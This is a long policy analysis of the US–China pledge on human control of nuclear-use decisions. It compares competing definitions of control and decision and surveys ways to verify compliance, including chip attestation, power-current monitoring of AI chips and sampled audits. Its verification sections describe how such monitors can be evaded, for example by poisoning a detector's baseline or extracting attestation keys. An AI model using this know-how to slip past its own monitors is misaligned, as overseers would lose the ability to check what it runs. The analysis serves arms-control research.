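The two governments could probably agree on what counts as using a nuclear weapon, and could avoid most arguments about what counts as AI. "Decision" and "human control" would be harder to agree on, because a clear definition of either would settle how far software may shape what a leader believes about an attack. Neither government is publicly known to have tried to define any of these words for the Lima statement. American and Chinese experts have compared definitions unofficially, and their work shows where the difficulties are.

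### One case under three formulas

Three different wordings are in use. The Lima statement calls for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 American wording calls for a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. The Shenzhen understanding calls for human involvement in major military actions.

In a hypothetical case, software combines radar and satellite data, rates an attack as 97 percent likely, and recommends one of the prepared responses. The leader reads the rating and recommendation, and approves the response four minutes later.

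| Step | Lima statement | American wording of 2022 | Shenzhen understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software combines the data | Not covered | Human in the loop, if the step is "critical" | Probably not covered |
| Software rates the attack | Not covered | Human in the loop, on any natural reading | Unclear |
| Software recommends a response | Not covered | Human in the loop, on any natural reading | Unclear |
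| Leader approves it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The Lima statement permits the whole sequence. It sets no minimum time for the decision and does not require the leader to consult a second source or understand how the software reached its rating.

Under the American wording, someone should approve the rating before it reaches the president. An official could argue that the president is the human in the loop, but then the word "informing" would add nothing. The wording doesn't specify what that person must check before approving the rating, so a five-second glance at the screen might be enough.

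The result under the Shenzhen understanding depends on which of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's phrases one uses. His broadest, in the AsiaOne report, covers "any military decisions that SI makes". A human has to take part in making a 97 percent rating if the rating counts as a decision, but only the leader's approval matters if it is just information.

Under all three formulas, a leader could therefore start a nuclear war over a false alarm without either government violating its commitment. The American wording would at least give an officer a chance to catch the error first.

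If, in the same case, the leader could not be reached and a colonel approved the response, the Lima and Shenzhen formulas would still be satisfied, since neither specifies which human must act. The American wording refers to the president's decisions, and it also covers the decision to stop using nuclear weapons, which the other two formulas do not mention.

### "Decision" and "use"

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that participants in the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already agreed, seven months before Lima, that humans must control, and be responsible for, the "final decision" to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence is similar but omits the word "final". A lawyer could therefore argue that it also covers earlier decisions, such as declaring a warning genuine, but there is no sign that either government meant this.

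The two groups of experts have also explained the nearest military terms, and their explanations differ. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the Americans define a "decision point" as a point in space and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese experts, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), compare it to decision-making, in which a commander receives an order, works out what superiors intend, judges the situation and decides what the troops will do. (CISS is the university's Center for International Security and Strategy.)

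The Chinese description of deciding includes judging the situation. If it were applied to nuclear weapons, human control would also have to cover attack assessment. But the entry describes a commander who takes orders from superiors, not a head of state, so it is weak evidence of what Xi accepted in Lima.

The word "use" causes trouble mainly in paraphrases of the statement. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes the Lima agreement as covering decisions to "deploy" nuclear weapons. To specialists, deploying a weapon means placing it with operational forces, as China would do if it took warheads out of storage and mounted them on missiles. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese contributors Sun Chenghao and Qi Haotian both describe the principle more broadly, as human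 control over nuclear weapons and not just over the decision to use them.

The two governments could settle the meaning of "use" in one sentence by defining it as launching or detonating a nuclear weapon, which is probably what both already mean. But this definition would openly exclude threats, higher alert levels and the movement of warheads, and some officials might take that as permission to automate those steps.

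### AI and "super intelligence"

The American experts use the Pentagon's 2018 definition of AI as the ability of machines to do tasks "that normally require human intelligence", such as recognizing patterns. The Chinese experts quote a 2018 white paper on technical standards, which defines AI as the use of computers to simulate and extend human intelligence, perceive the environment, acquire knowledge and apply it to get the best results.

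An old warning program that raises an alarm whenever a heat signal passes a fixed threshold probably counts as AI under the American definition, because a person would otherwise have to recognize the launch. It may not count under the Chinese definition, because it acquires no knowledge. A ban on "AI" in some part of nuclear command could therefore cover a program in one country but not the same program in the other.

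Negotiators can avoid most of this problem by naming what a system does instead of the technology it uses. A rule about software that rates attacks or ranks responses would apply no matter how engineers built the software. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons already works this way, since it doesn't mention AI.

The term "artificial intelligence" has become less stable because the United States has changed its official vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term with "super intelligence". Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the order applies to agencies' official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged. American diplomats may therefore have to negotiate about "SI" while section 1638 of the 2025 defense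 act, the one American statute on the subject, still refers to "artificial intelligence".

Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence", Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That period ended in late November, but in early December Giella (2026) still found the term unclear in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The Chinese glossary adds a small complication by using "SI" as an abbreviation for swarm intelligence, in which many simple units cooperate on a complex task.

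A joint text could easily solve this problem by stating that "SI" in the American version and "AI" in the Chinese version mean the same thing. The matching summaries of the September summit already imply that they do.

### What it takes to be in control

Experts in both countries have tried to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. The American glossary gives it three components:

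- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

The Chinese experts point out that the phrase is not an official military term. They understand it to mean that humans confirm critical steps, such as verifying a target and carrying out a strike, and do not rely "exclusively" on the judgment of sensors or AI.

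The imagined case would fail both tests if the leader saw only the rating and the recommendation. The leader would be relying exclusively on software. The leader would also not be well informed, because a figure of 97 percent means little to someone who doesn't know the assumption behind it.

If the software had assumed a 1 in 100 chance of attack before considering the sensor data, and the right figure was 1 in 10,000, the same data would support a rating of only 24 percent. In four minutes, a person might be able to ask what the software had assumed but could hardly find out whether it was right.

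Both groups of experts set a higher standard than any of the three government formulas. They were writing about weapons in general, and neither glossary is official, but they agree closely enough to suggest a sentence for negotiators: the person deciding must have information that does not come from the software and must be free to reject its advice.

In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li Qiang, a military law scholar in the Tsinghua group, considers another way to define control. He suggests that lawyers could apply to AI systems, by analogy, two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organizes, coordinates or plans the group's military actions, in addition to funding or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular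 act.

The choice between overall control and effective control would matter a great deal for nuclear weapons. A leader who set the rules for an automatic launch system and approved it years in advance would have overall control of the system but not effective control of the launch. The Lima statement fits effective control, the stricter test, better because it refers to a decision, but the word "control" alone does not rule out overall control.

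The two sides also differ on what it means to lose control. For the American experts, it means that humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Li's definition also includes a system that fails to operate as humans intended. If an American warning system raised a false alarm and officers caught it, the two sides could sincerely disagree at a dangerous time about what had happened. The Americans might say that people had been in control throughout, while a Chinese official using Li's definition could say that the system had been out of control.

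### Two standards for autonomous weapons

Each government has a published standard for autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them, as Qi explains in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. China divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and wants to prohibit the second group. Its 2022 working paper, which Tsinghua CISS quotes, lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon.

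The American standard is flexible, because "appropriate" can mean close supervision for one weapon and very little for another. Officials could hold that nuclear weapons always require the highest level of supervision, but the quoted phrase does not commit them to that. The directive also defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after someone activates it. The software in the imagined case only advises, so it falls outside the definition.

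The Chinese standard is firmer but covers very little. The table shows how it applies to a fully automatic retaliation system, like the version of Perimeter that Soviet planners considered and rejected.

| Chinese criterion | Would the automatic system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole mission | Yes, if nobody has to approve the launch |
| No means of stopping it after activation | No, if leaders can switch it off before it fires |
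| Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Arguably not, if it waits for signs of an attack and has set targets |
| Learns and develops beyond human prediction | No, if it follows fixed rules |

The working paper appears to ban only weapons that have all five characteristics, so this machine could be left out of the ban even though it would launch nuclear weapons on its own. It would not count as acceptable either, because acceptable weapons must always remain under human control and allow people to intervene at any time. The two categories could therefore both exclude one of the most dangerous nuclear systems anyone has seriously proposed.

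China would be unlikely to defend such a system. In March 2026 its defense ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, called for all relevant weapon systems to be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reported Pentagon demands that American companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI, so he had reason to emphasize restraint. But his remark comes closer than the five criteria to what a nuclear agreement needs.

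The Chinese paper is also unclear about early warning. It treats autonomy outside the "killing chain" as harmless and gives reconnaissance drones as an example, yet it lists observation as the first step in that chain. A warning satellite observes to support a decision about firing, so a Chinese official could count it as either inside or outside the chain.

Both standards would need changes to apply to nuclear command. The most useful part of the Chinese paper is the requirement that people be able to intervene at any time. For a nuclear order, that would have to mean any time before launch, since nobody can recall a silo missile after launch. The American directive requires designers to leave room for human judgment, and negotiators could extend that requirement from weapons to the software that advises on their use.

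### What earlier glossaries settled

In 2008 a committee of American and Chinese scientists published the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, which lists about 1,000 terms. The committee members did not speak for their governments, so they did not have to defend official positions. According to the National Academies, this work led to an official glossary by the five nuclear powers that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

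China coordinated that project. The five formed a working group in 2011 and published a first edition in 2015. In Beijing in January 2019, they decided on a second phase. They held three meetings there and one in London, and finished the new edition in 2021. It gives each term in English, Chinese, French and Russian. China submitted it to the treaty's members on behalf of all five (P5 2021, cover note).

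The five governments mostly chose safe subjects. The 60 new terms cover topics such as nuclear testing, materials, energy and safety. The section on strategic policy has only three entries: not aiming missiles at any country in peacetime, publicly declared nuclear policy, and promises to help a non-nuclear state that faces nuclear aggression. No chapter of the new edition covers command and control or early warning. The P5 (2022) also state in the foreword that the glossary has no legal status and does not commit any country, legally or politically, to any position.

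That caution limits the project's value as a model, but the project does show that China is willing to lead official work on nuclear terms when the result binds nobody. It also weakens Russia's objection that pledges on AI are premature because governments have not agreed on what the words mean. Russia belongs to a group that has twice agreed on nuclear definitions, and Russia could propose "human control" for the next edition.

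The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has done the most work on defining terms for AI itself. The Chinese team initially proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two sides reached a joint interpretation of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In August 2024 the Americans published their own list to accompany the Chinese one. The teams then turned to AI risks, proposing 20 more terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

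Each side wrote its own definitions to show the other what it meant, so China Daily's term for the result, a "shared glossary", is misleading. The Americans state that their definitions are not official. Their list defines command and control, strategic stability and loss of control, but not early warning, attack assessment or the decision to use nuclear weapons, the terms that a longer version of the Lima statement would need most.

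### How precise to be

The case for vagueness rests on what happened in 2024. China did not endorse the long Seoul document on military AI but accepted one short sentence two months later. Free Malaysia Today reported that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called human control over nuclear use a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. If he had insisted on definitions, Chinese officials would have had to discuss how their warning and command systems work, and China might not have accepted even that sentence. Qi makes a related argument about military AI in general, that the two countries should jointly support even a minimal principle that lacks complete benchmarks for carrying it out.

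Definitions can also do harm. A government that accepts a list of forbidden uses may treat everything else as allowed, and any list of technologies will quickly become outdated.

The argument for precise wording is that the disagreements exist even if nobody writes them down. If Beijing learned during a crisis that American software had rated the chance of a Chinese attack and recommended a response, it might accuse Washington of breaking the Lima statement. Washington would answer that the president still had to decide. Officials would then argue about the word "decision" when they most needed to trust each other. Vague wording also makes the pledge hard to carry out, because an officer who buys or approves software cannot tell from the Lima statement which software to reject.

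Sun's proposal combines the two approaches. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and advises against rushing into substantive military talks. But he wants the two sides to break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into steps, identify the risks at each, and look for red lines that both can accept.

The two governments would probably do best to agree on cases before definitions. Each could privately answer the same questions about a dozen imagined situations, including the one with the 97 percent rating, and then the two could compare answers. Neither would have to describe a real system, and the public sentence could stay as short as it is. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have already agreed to form a working group on military AI scenarios, so officials would not have to start from nothing. If both governments said that a leader must not act on the software's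 rating alone, they could add that rule to the pledge without defining "control".

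## Could either side check that the other was complying?

Neither government can currently check with any confidence whether the other is keeping the pledge. Each can learn a good deal about the other's rules, exercises and equipment, but no known method would show that a leader, rather than software, had decided to use nuclear weapons. Techniques for checking AI are improving, but researchers designed most of them for large data centers, and they are poorly suited to a small, secret warning center.

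Arms controllers don't expect verification to be perfect. In *AI Verification*, a study for a research center at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt (2021) borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary. It requires that each side be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other any benefit from it. Mittelsteadt adds that weaker checks still help if a cheater can't be sure of escaping detection. The Lima statement falls far short of Nitze's standard, because one side might see no sign that the other's software had ordered a launch until the missiles were in the air.

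### Why software is hard to inspect

Nuclear treaties have mostly limited objects that satellites can photograph and inspectors can count, such as silos, submarines and missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that these checks rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat. Inspectors at a civilian nuclear plant can also measure how enriched the uranium is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) states that inspectors at an AI data center would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from forbidden computing.

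Software is also easy to change. Rebuilding a destroyed silo takes months and is visible from space, but an operator can load a different program in minutes and restore the old one before the next inspection. An inspector's finding would therefore be out of date almost immediately unless a device monitored the machine continuously.

Secrecy is probably the hardest obstacle. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarizes an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is rare. Inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying, because an inspector who confirms that an army lacks one kind of weapon may also see which kinds it has. Coe and Vaynman consider this a primary cause of failed arms control.

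The extra information would be unusually dangerous in nuclear command. An adversary who knew how Chinese software tells a missile from a false signal could learn to disguise a missile, and one who knew how American launch orders travel could plan to block them. Speakers on ChinaTalk raised the same problem when discussing how to enforce the Lima statement. Anyone checking it would need to know how each military is adopting AI, which is "obviously a well-kept secret".

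Even full access to the machines would not prove that a side was complying, because the pledge is about human control. A launch system with no AI could still operate without human control, since 1980s technology was enough to launch missiles automatically. A record that the leader pressed a key would not show that the leader had independent information or felt free to refuse.

### Seven possible checks

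The measures below run roughly from least to most intrusive. The first four depend on what a government chooses to tell or show.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of policy | What a government says it allows | Whether its forces obey | Almost none |
| Exchange on procedures | Who must approve each step | Unwritten habits; what software does before the approval | Timing and chain of command |
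| Description of testing standards | How a government decides that software is fit for use | Whether the system in service passed | Known weaknesses, if the exchange includes results |
| Staged demonstration | That one system can wait for a person | Whether the real system is the same, or has another mode | Layout and pace of a command post |
| Inspection of isolated hardware | That one machine takes no orders from AI | Other machines; later changes | Code, connections and flaws |
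| Cryptographic proof of software | That one machine loaded a particular program | Other machines; whether the program is safe | The code, unless the other side accepts only its fingerprint |
| Intelligence collection | Purchases, exercises and sometimes internal documents | Small changes to software | The collector's own sources, if it accuses anyone |

Declarations are easy to make and prove little on their own, but they give the other side something to compare with later evidence. An exchange on procedures would be more useful. If the United States explained that two officers must confirm an alarm before it goes further, and China later observed an exercise in which only one did, Chinese officials could ask about that specific difference.

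Testing standards may be easier to discuss than the systems themselves. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that because much AI has commercial origins, its standards and testing practices are already partly public and easier to cite in an agreement than a classified program. This works for general matters, such as how engineers approve an update, but less well for the most important tests, which check how warning software behaves during a rare kind of attack. A government that described those tests in detail would show its rival which attacks it had prepared for.

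In a staged demonstration, foreign officers might watch a duty officer reject a simulated alarm and see that no launch follows. They would learn that this system allows a human veto, but not whether the system in the real bunker had a second mode for wartime. A demonstration is better evidence of what a government wants others to believe than of what it does, because the host would choose the equipment, the scenario and the officer.

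### Inspecting one part of a system

Mittelsteadt proposes a way to inspect a military system without opening all of it. His study concerns drones and similar machines, but the method also suits a launch network. The owner divides the system into "quarantine zones", which stay closed, and "verification zones", which inspectors may examine. Inspectors assume that AI might be running anywhere in the quarantine zones. They start from the component that must stay under human control and trace where its instructions come from.

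A component passes if every instruction it receives comes from a terminal that a person operates inside the open zone. If any instruction can arrive from a closed zone, the inspectors treat the component as possibly under AI control. For nuclear launch, inspectors would start at the equipment that accepts an order and trace the order's path back to the terminal where a person types it. They would not need to see the warning software, the targets or the operating system.

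This method is far better suited to launch orders than to early warning. The owner of a launch network could put a short stretch of it in an open zone, but in a warning network, nearly everything an inspector wanted to trace would lead into a closed zone.

Mittelsteadt, who calls his list of suggestions "possibilities, not answers", also suggests that inspectors look for specialized AI chips. That check is weaker here than in a data center, because ordinary processors can run a small model. For monitoring after an inspection, he suggests measuring the faint radiation that electronics give off while running code, since a change in the pattern could reveal a change in the program. But a sensor that can do this would also be useful for spying on the program, and neither government would welcome one beside its launch equipment.

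### Proving which program is running

Cryptography could reduce the need for inspectors to read secret code. The best-developed method is attestation, in which a chip vouches for the software it has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a commercial version, which works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
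2. At startup, the hardware computes a fingerprint, called a hash, of the software it loads. Changing one character of the software would change the hash.
3. The chip signs the hash with its key.
4. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's credentials, then compares the hash with the expected one.

A government could register the hash of its launch software and later prove that a given machine still ran the same program. The hash would not show the other government how the program worked, which is also the method's main limitation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that attestation cannot convince an outsider that secret code is trustworthy, because the outsider doesn't know what the hash stands for. China could prove that it had not changed a program, but the United States still wouldn't know whether the program contained AI.

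A zero-knowledge proof might fill that gap by showing that the code meets an agreed condition without revealing the code itself. But according to the same survey, such a proof applies to a fixed copy of the code and does not show that the machine in use is running that copy. The two methods would therefore have to be used together.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes one way to test a model while keeping it secret. The owner sends the encrypted model to a protected part of a computer, and an auditor sends the test there. The computer runs the test inside the protected area and publishes a signed result, which ties the score to the hashes of that model and that test. Two governments could use this method to show that a warning model had passed a test, but they would first have to agree on the test. A realistic one would need data on how American or Chinese missiles look to a sensor.

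A more basic problem is that the government being checked has physical possession of the hardware in its nuclear command posts, and can call on the country's best engineers to tamper with it. *πCreds* (2026) reports that attackers with physical access can extract the signing key by inserting a device between the processor and its memory, which "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". Commercial vendors do not promise to stop this kind of attack.

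The two sides would also need a chip that both trusted. Beijing would hardly accept a signature from an American chip as proof that American forces were complying, and Washington would have the same objection to a Chinese chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips still needs research before governments can rely on it for rules or treaties.

### What researchers have tested

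The most relevant recent experiment measures a chip's electric current instead of relying on the chip's own reports. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The operator declared that the chip would only answer queries or sit idle. The monitor learned the current patterns of that permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else, in this case hidden training of a model.

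Under those conditions, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated training with permitted work, it caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a chip running all year would produce about a thousand, and each would give one government a reason to question the other about its nuclear forces.

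The monitor's reliability depended on its record of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training, about a minute and a half, to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, detection of one disguised form of training fell to zero. No false alarms on permitted work revealed the problem. A government could do the same, because inspectors would have to record the permitted work on the government's own equipment.

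Two other experiments that Kimpson summarizes trained software to recognize forbidden work from examples. They reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but in one, detection fell to 43 percent when the work was disguised in a way the software had not learned. Kimpson's approach avoids that weakness because it needs no examples of cheating, which matters for nuclear command because nobody could list all the ways to hide an AI. But Kimpson's experiment tested for training, which makes a chip work hard in a regular pattern. Warning software would use a model that is already trained, perhaps for a fraction of a second at a time. No published test is known to have detected a small model running beside radar software.

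Network monitoring is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data center, but the team has not built it. An auditor would keep the hashes and later demand the original data behind some of them for a separate secure facility to check. The owner could see every signal sent to the auditor, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor. The design assumes that someone is already watching the building for hidden cables and transmitters.

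Auditors would check only a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With 3,200 checks, an auditor has a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand. Sampling suits a rule on training large models, because a violation of that rule produces many records. But a nuclear violation might be a single message, and if one record in a million were false, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding it.

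Most of this research deals with AI projects much larger than a military system might need. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent layers of checks. Three use security features in chips, network taps or power sensors. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The researchers consider projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they concede that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military purposes. A program that recognizes missile plumes would probably need far less computing power than those projects.

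Baker and colleagues think governments could become confident in the full set of verification layers after much more research, and that whistleblowing and interviews could start soonest. Those two would be least effective in nuclear command, because they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, and both governments choose nuclear personnel partly for loyalty. An officer on either side who reported a secret program to the other government would be committing espionage.

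The tests also involved a much weaker opponent than a treaty would face. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Kimpson's simulated operator did not adjust its disguises to the detector.

### What intelligence agencies could find

Both governments already collect intelligence on each other, which requires no agreement. Their agencies can follow procurement, job advertisements, technical papers and exercises, and they sometimes recruit a source or intercept a document. They are more likely to notice a large program to automate warning than a new version of existing software.

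Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt new technology much more slowly than companies develop it. If so, putting AI throughout a warning system would take a government years of contracts, training and exercises, leaving traces that may help the other side check compliance.

The most informative way to check compliance would be to break into the other side's nuclear network, which a promise against cyber interference would forbid. The other side might also mistake the intrusion for preparation to disable its forces. An agency that found a violation by spying could seldom prove it publicly without revealing how it knew, and Baker and colleagues note that third parties would find such evidence hard to verify.

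### Earlier agreements and how each side could check them

Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem over nuclear tests (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). In early 1963, the United States wanted a complete test ban to include at least seven inspections a year of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They never agreed on a number. That August they signed a narrower treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, but did not ban underground tests.

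Other agreements reduced nuclear risk without inspections, but they differ greatly in how easily one party could notice that the other had stopped complying.

| Agreement | Main term | How a party could check |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, June 20, 1963 | A direct telegraph link between the capitals for emergencies | Send test messages |
| US–Soviet launch notification, May 31, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of long-range ballistic missile launches | Compare notices with the launches it detects |
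| US–Russian detargeting, January 14, 1994 | Neither side's strategic missiles aimed at the other, from May 30 that year | No way to check |
| US–Chinese detargeting, June 27, 1998 | Neither side's strategic nuclear weapons aimed at the other | No way to check |
| Russian–Chinese launch notification, October 13, 2009 | Advance notice of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets | Compare notices with the launches it detects |

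The hotline was set up after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the US and Soviet leaders had taken hours to arrive. It carried text, not speech. Operators sent test messages around the clock, so each side knew that the equipment worked, but the tests could not show that a leader would answer.

Launch notification is stronger because a missile launch is hard to hide, so an unannounced one stands out. The notice also gives warning officers a harmless explanation for a launch before they detect it. Russia and China extended their notification agreement for ten years in 2020, which shows that Beijing can accept a standing duty to report some of its missile activity to another nuclear power. China and the United States have no known comparable agreement.

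The detargeting pledges that Bill Clinton made separately with Boris Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin are the closest precedents for the Lima statement. Satellites cannot detect where a missile is programmed to go, and crews could restore a wartime target within minutes. The pledges had some practical use, since an American missile launched by accident would head for the open ocean. They also lasted, at least on paper; the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated the principle in January 2022.

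Critics can fairly say that the pledges lasted because they constrained so little. A government could keep its promise in peacetime and reverse it in the first minutes of a crisis, when it would matter. An unverified promise about AI has the same weakness if a system contains an automatic mode that leaders can switch on. The promise would be somewhat stronger if engineers never built that mode, because adding and testing one takes much longer than changing a target.

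### When an unverified promise can hold

Supporters of the Lima statement can answer that a promise needs no inspectors if nobody wants to break it. Even if the other side cheats, a leader has good reason not to let software start a nuclear war, because doing so gives up the most important power of the office and risks a fault destroying the country. An American president would not become safer by copying a Chinese system that could launch by mistake. Perry World House similarly observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow the idea of an AI launching weapons by itself, although they have not formally renounced it.

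Keeping a violation secret removes part of the reason for it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) finds some evidence, even among policymakers, that automated launch systems could make nuclear threats more credible. That would be a real benefit, but only if the enemy knew about the system, so a government seeking it would have to reveal its own violation. A secret system could still reassure leaders who feared that an attack would kill them before they could retaliate. That motive is strongest for a government that doubts its submarines, mobile missiles or backup commanders would survive.

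As a rough rule, cheating is worthwhile when its benefit is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from being caught. If AI control of a launch has no net benefit, a government has no reason to cheat even when the chance of detection is zero. Suppose instead, to use invented numbers, that a faster warning system is worth 5 units to a government and exposure would do it 50 units of harm. The other side would then need more than a 10 percent chance of discovering the system to deter cheating. The same weak verification could therefore be enough for a promise about launch control but not for one about warning systems.

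AI does offer a benefit in early warning and decision support, where it could save time. General Anthony Cotton, the former head of US Strategic Command, also cited growing threats, large volumes of sensor data and cybersecurity as reasons to need AI, according to TechSpot. A government could get these benefits in secret, because none of them depends on the enemy knowing about the software.

Fear of the other side adds to the incentive. If American commanders suspected that China's warning system had become faster, they would want the same improvement even without proof. Chinese commanders would reason the same way. A ban could then fail even if both governments preferred that neither used AI for warning, because each would worry about being the only one to comply.

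People might cheat without realizing it. An officer who buys a better filter for radar signals is trying to do the job well, and may not regard the product as AI. This is less likely with launch authority, because everyone involved would recognize the change.

Speed could turn out to be worth less than commanders expect, and a government worried about errors shared across its sensors might keep one warning channel without machine learning for its own protection. This is the best reason to think that an unverified rule requiring such a channel could hold. A total ban on machine learning in early warning, by contrast, would require each government to give up something useful and trust its rival to do the same.

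### Proposals for building confidence

Since nobody can verify the pledge properly, most recent proposals aim at better communication. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the new US–Chinese dialogue and incident channel should be judged by whether they improve communication. She treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they contain no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI. She looks to the Cold War for guidance but warns that AI and today's rivalry raise new difficulties.

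Her distinction gives a fairer way to judge the channel. If an American program misbehaved, the channel could help Chinese officials who had to decide quickly whether someone had ordered the action, though it cannot show that China keeps AI away from its launch systems.

Two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue made more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also wants a shared definition of meaningful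 human control and a military hotline for AI incidents, which either government could use to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

A hotline works only if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. She attributes this to a system in which no one wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A false alarm about missiles would leave only minutes to respond. A hotline would therefore be more useful after a cyber incident than during an apparent attack, unless Xi authorized duty officers in advance to give simple factual answers.

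Regular meetings might make that easier. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum that draws on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea, which rest on a 1998 agreement. They argue that such talks survive when meetings follow a schedule, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Talks on nuclear warning would be narrow enough if officials discussed only how to handle a suspected false alarm. A regular schedule would be harder to maintain, since China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

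The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, takes a similar view of timing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system to help prevent conflicts or stop them from escalating. Such a system could keep leaders in contact after an attack had damaged ordinary links, but it could not solve the problem Freeman describes, because it could not make a silent government reply.

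Few of these ideas have reached official talks on nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice or enforce it. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen could become the first such discussion, but it still has no date.

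The most useful addition would be an old measure, an agreement that the United States and China notify each other before missile launches. There are already launches to announce, since China carried out another missile test over the Pacific in July 2026, according to Perry World House. Notification would give officers and software on both sides reliable grounds for discounting some alarms, and each government could check the other's compliance with its existing sensors. It would not reveal whether either side used AI. The two could later add notices of large exercises that involve their warning systems, although those would be harder for outsiders to check.

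## What would each government gain or lose from a firmer commitment?

Both governments could accept a stricter rule on launch orders while giving up almost nothing, because neither leader wants to lose that power to a machine. Under other extensions, China would have to give up some of the secrecy that protects its smaller arsenal, and the United States would have to give up some uses of AI and cyber operations in fields where it thinks it leads. Supporters and critics of the Lima statement disagree mainly about whether a promise that requires so little makes it easier to obtain the harder ones.

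### What China wants to protect

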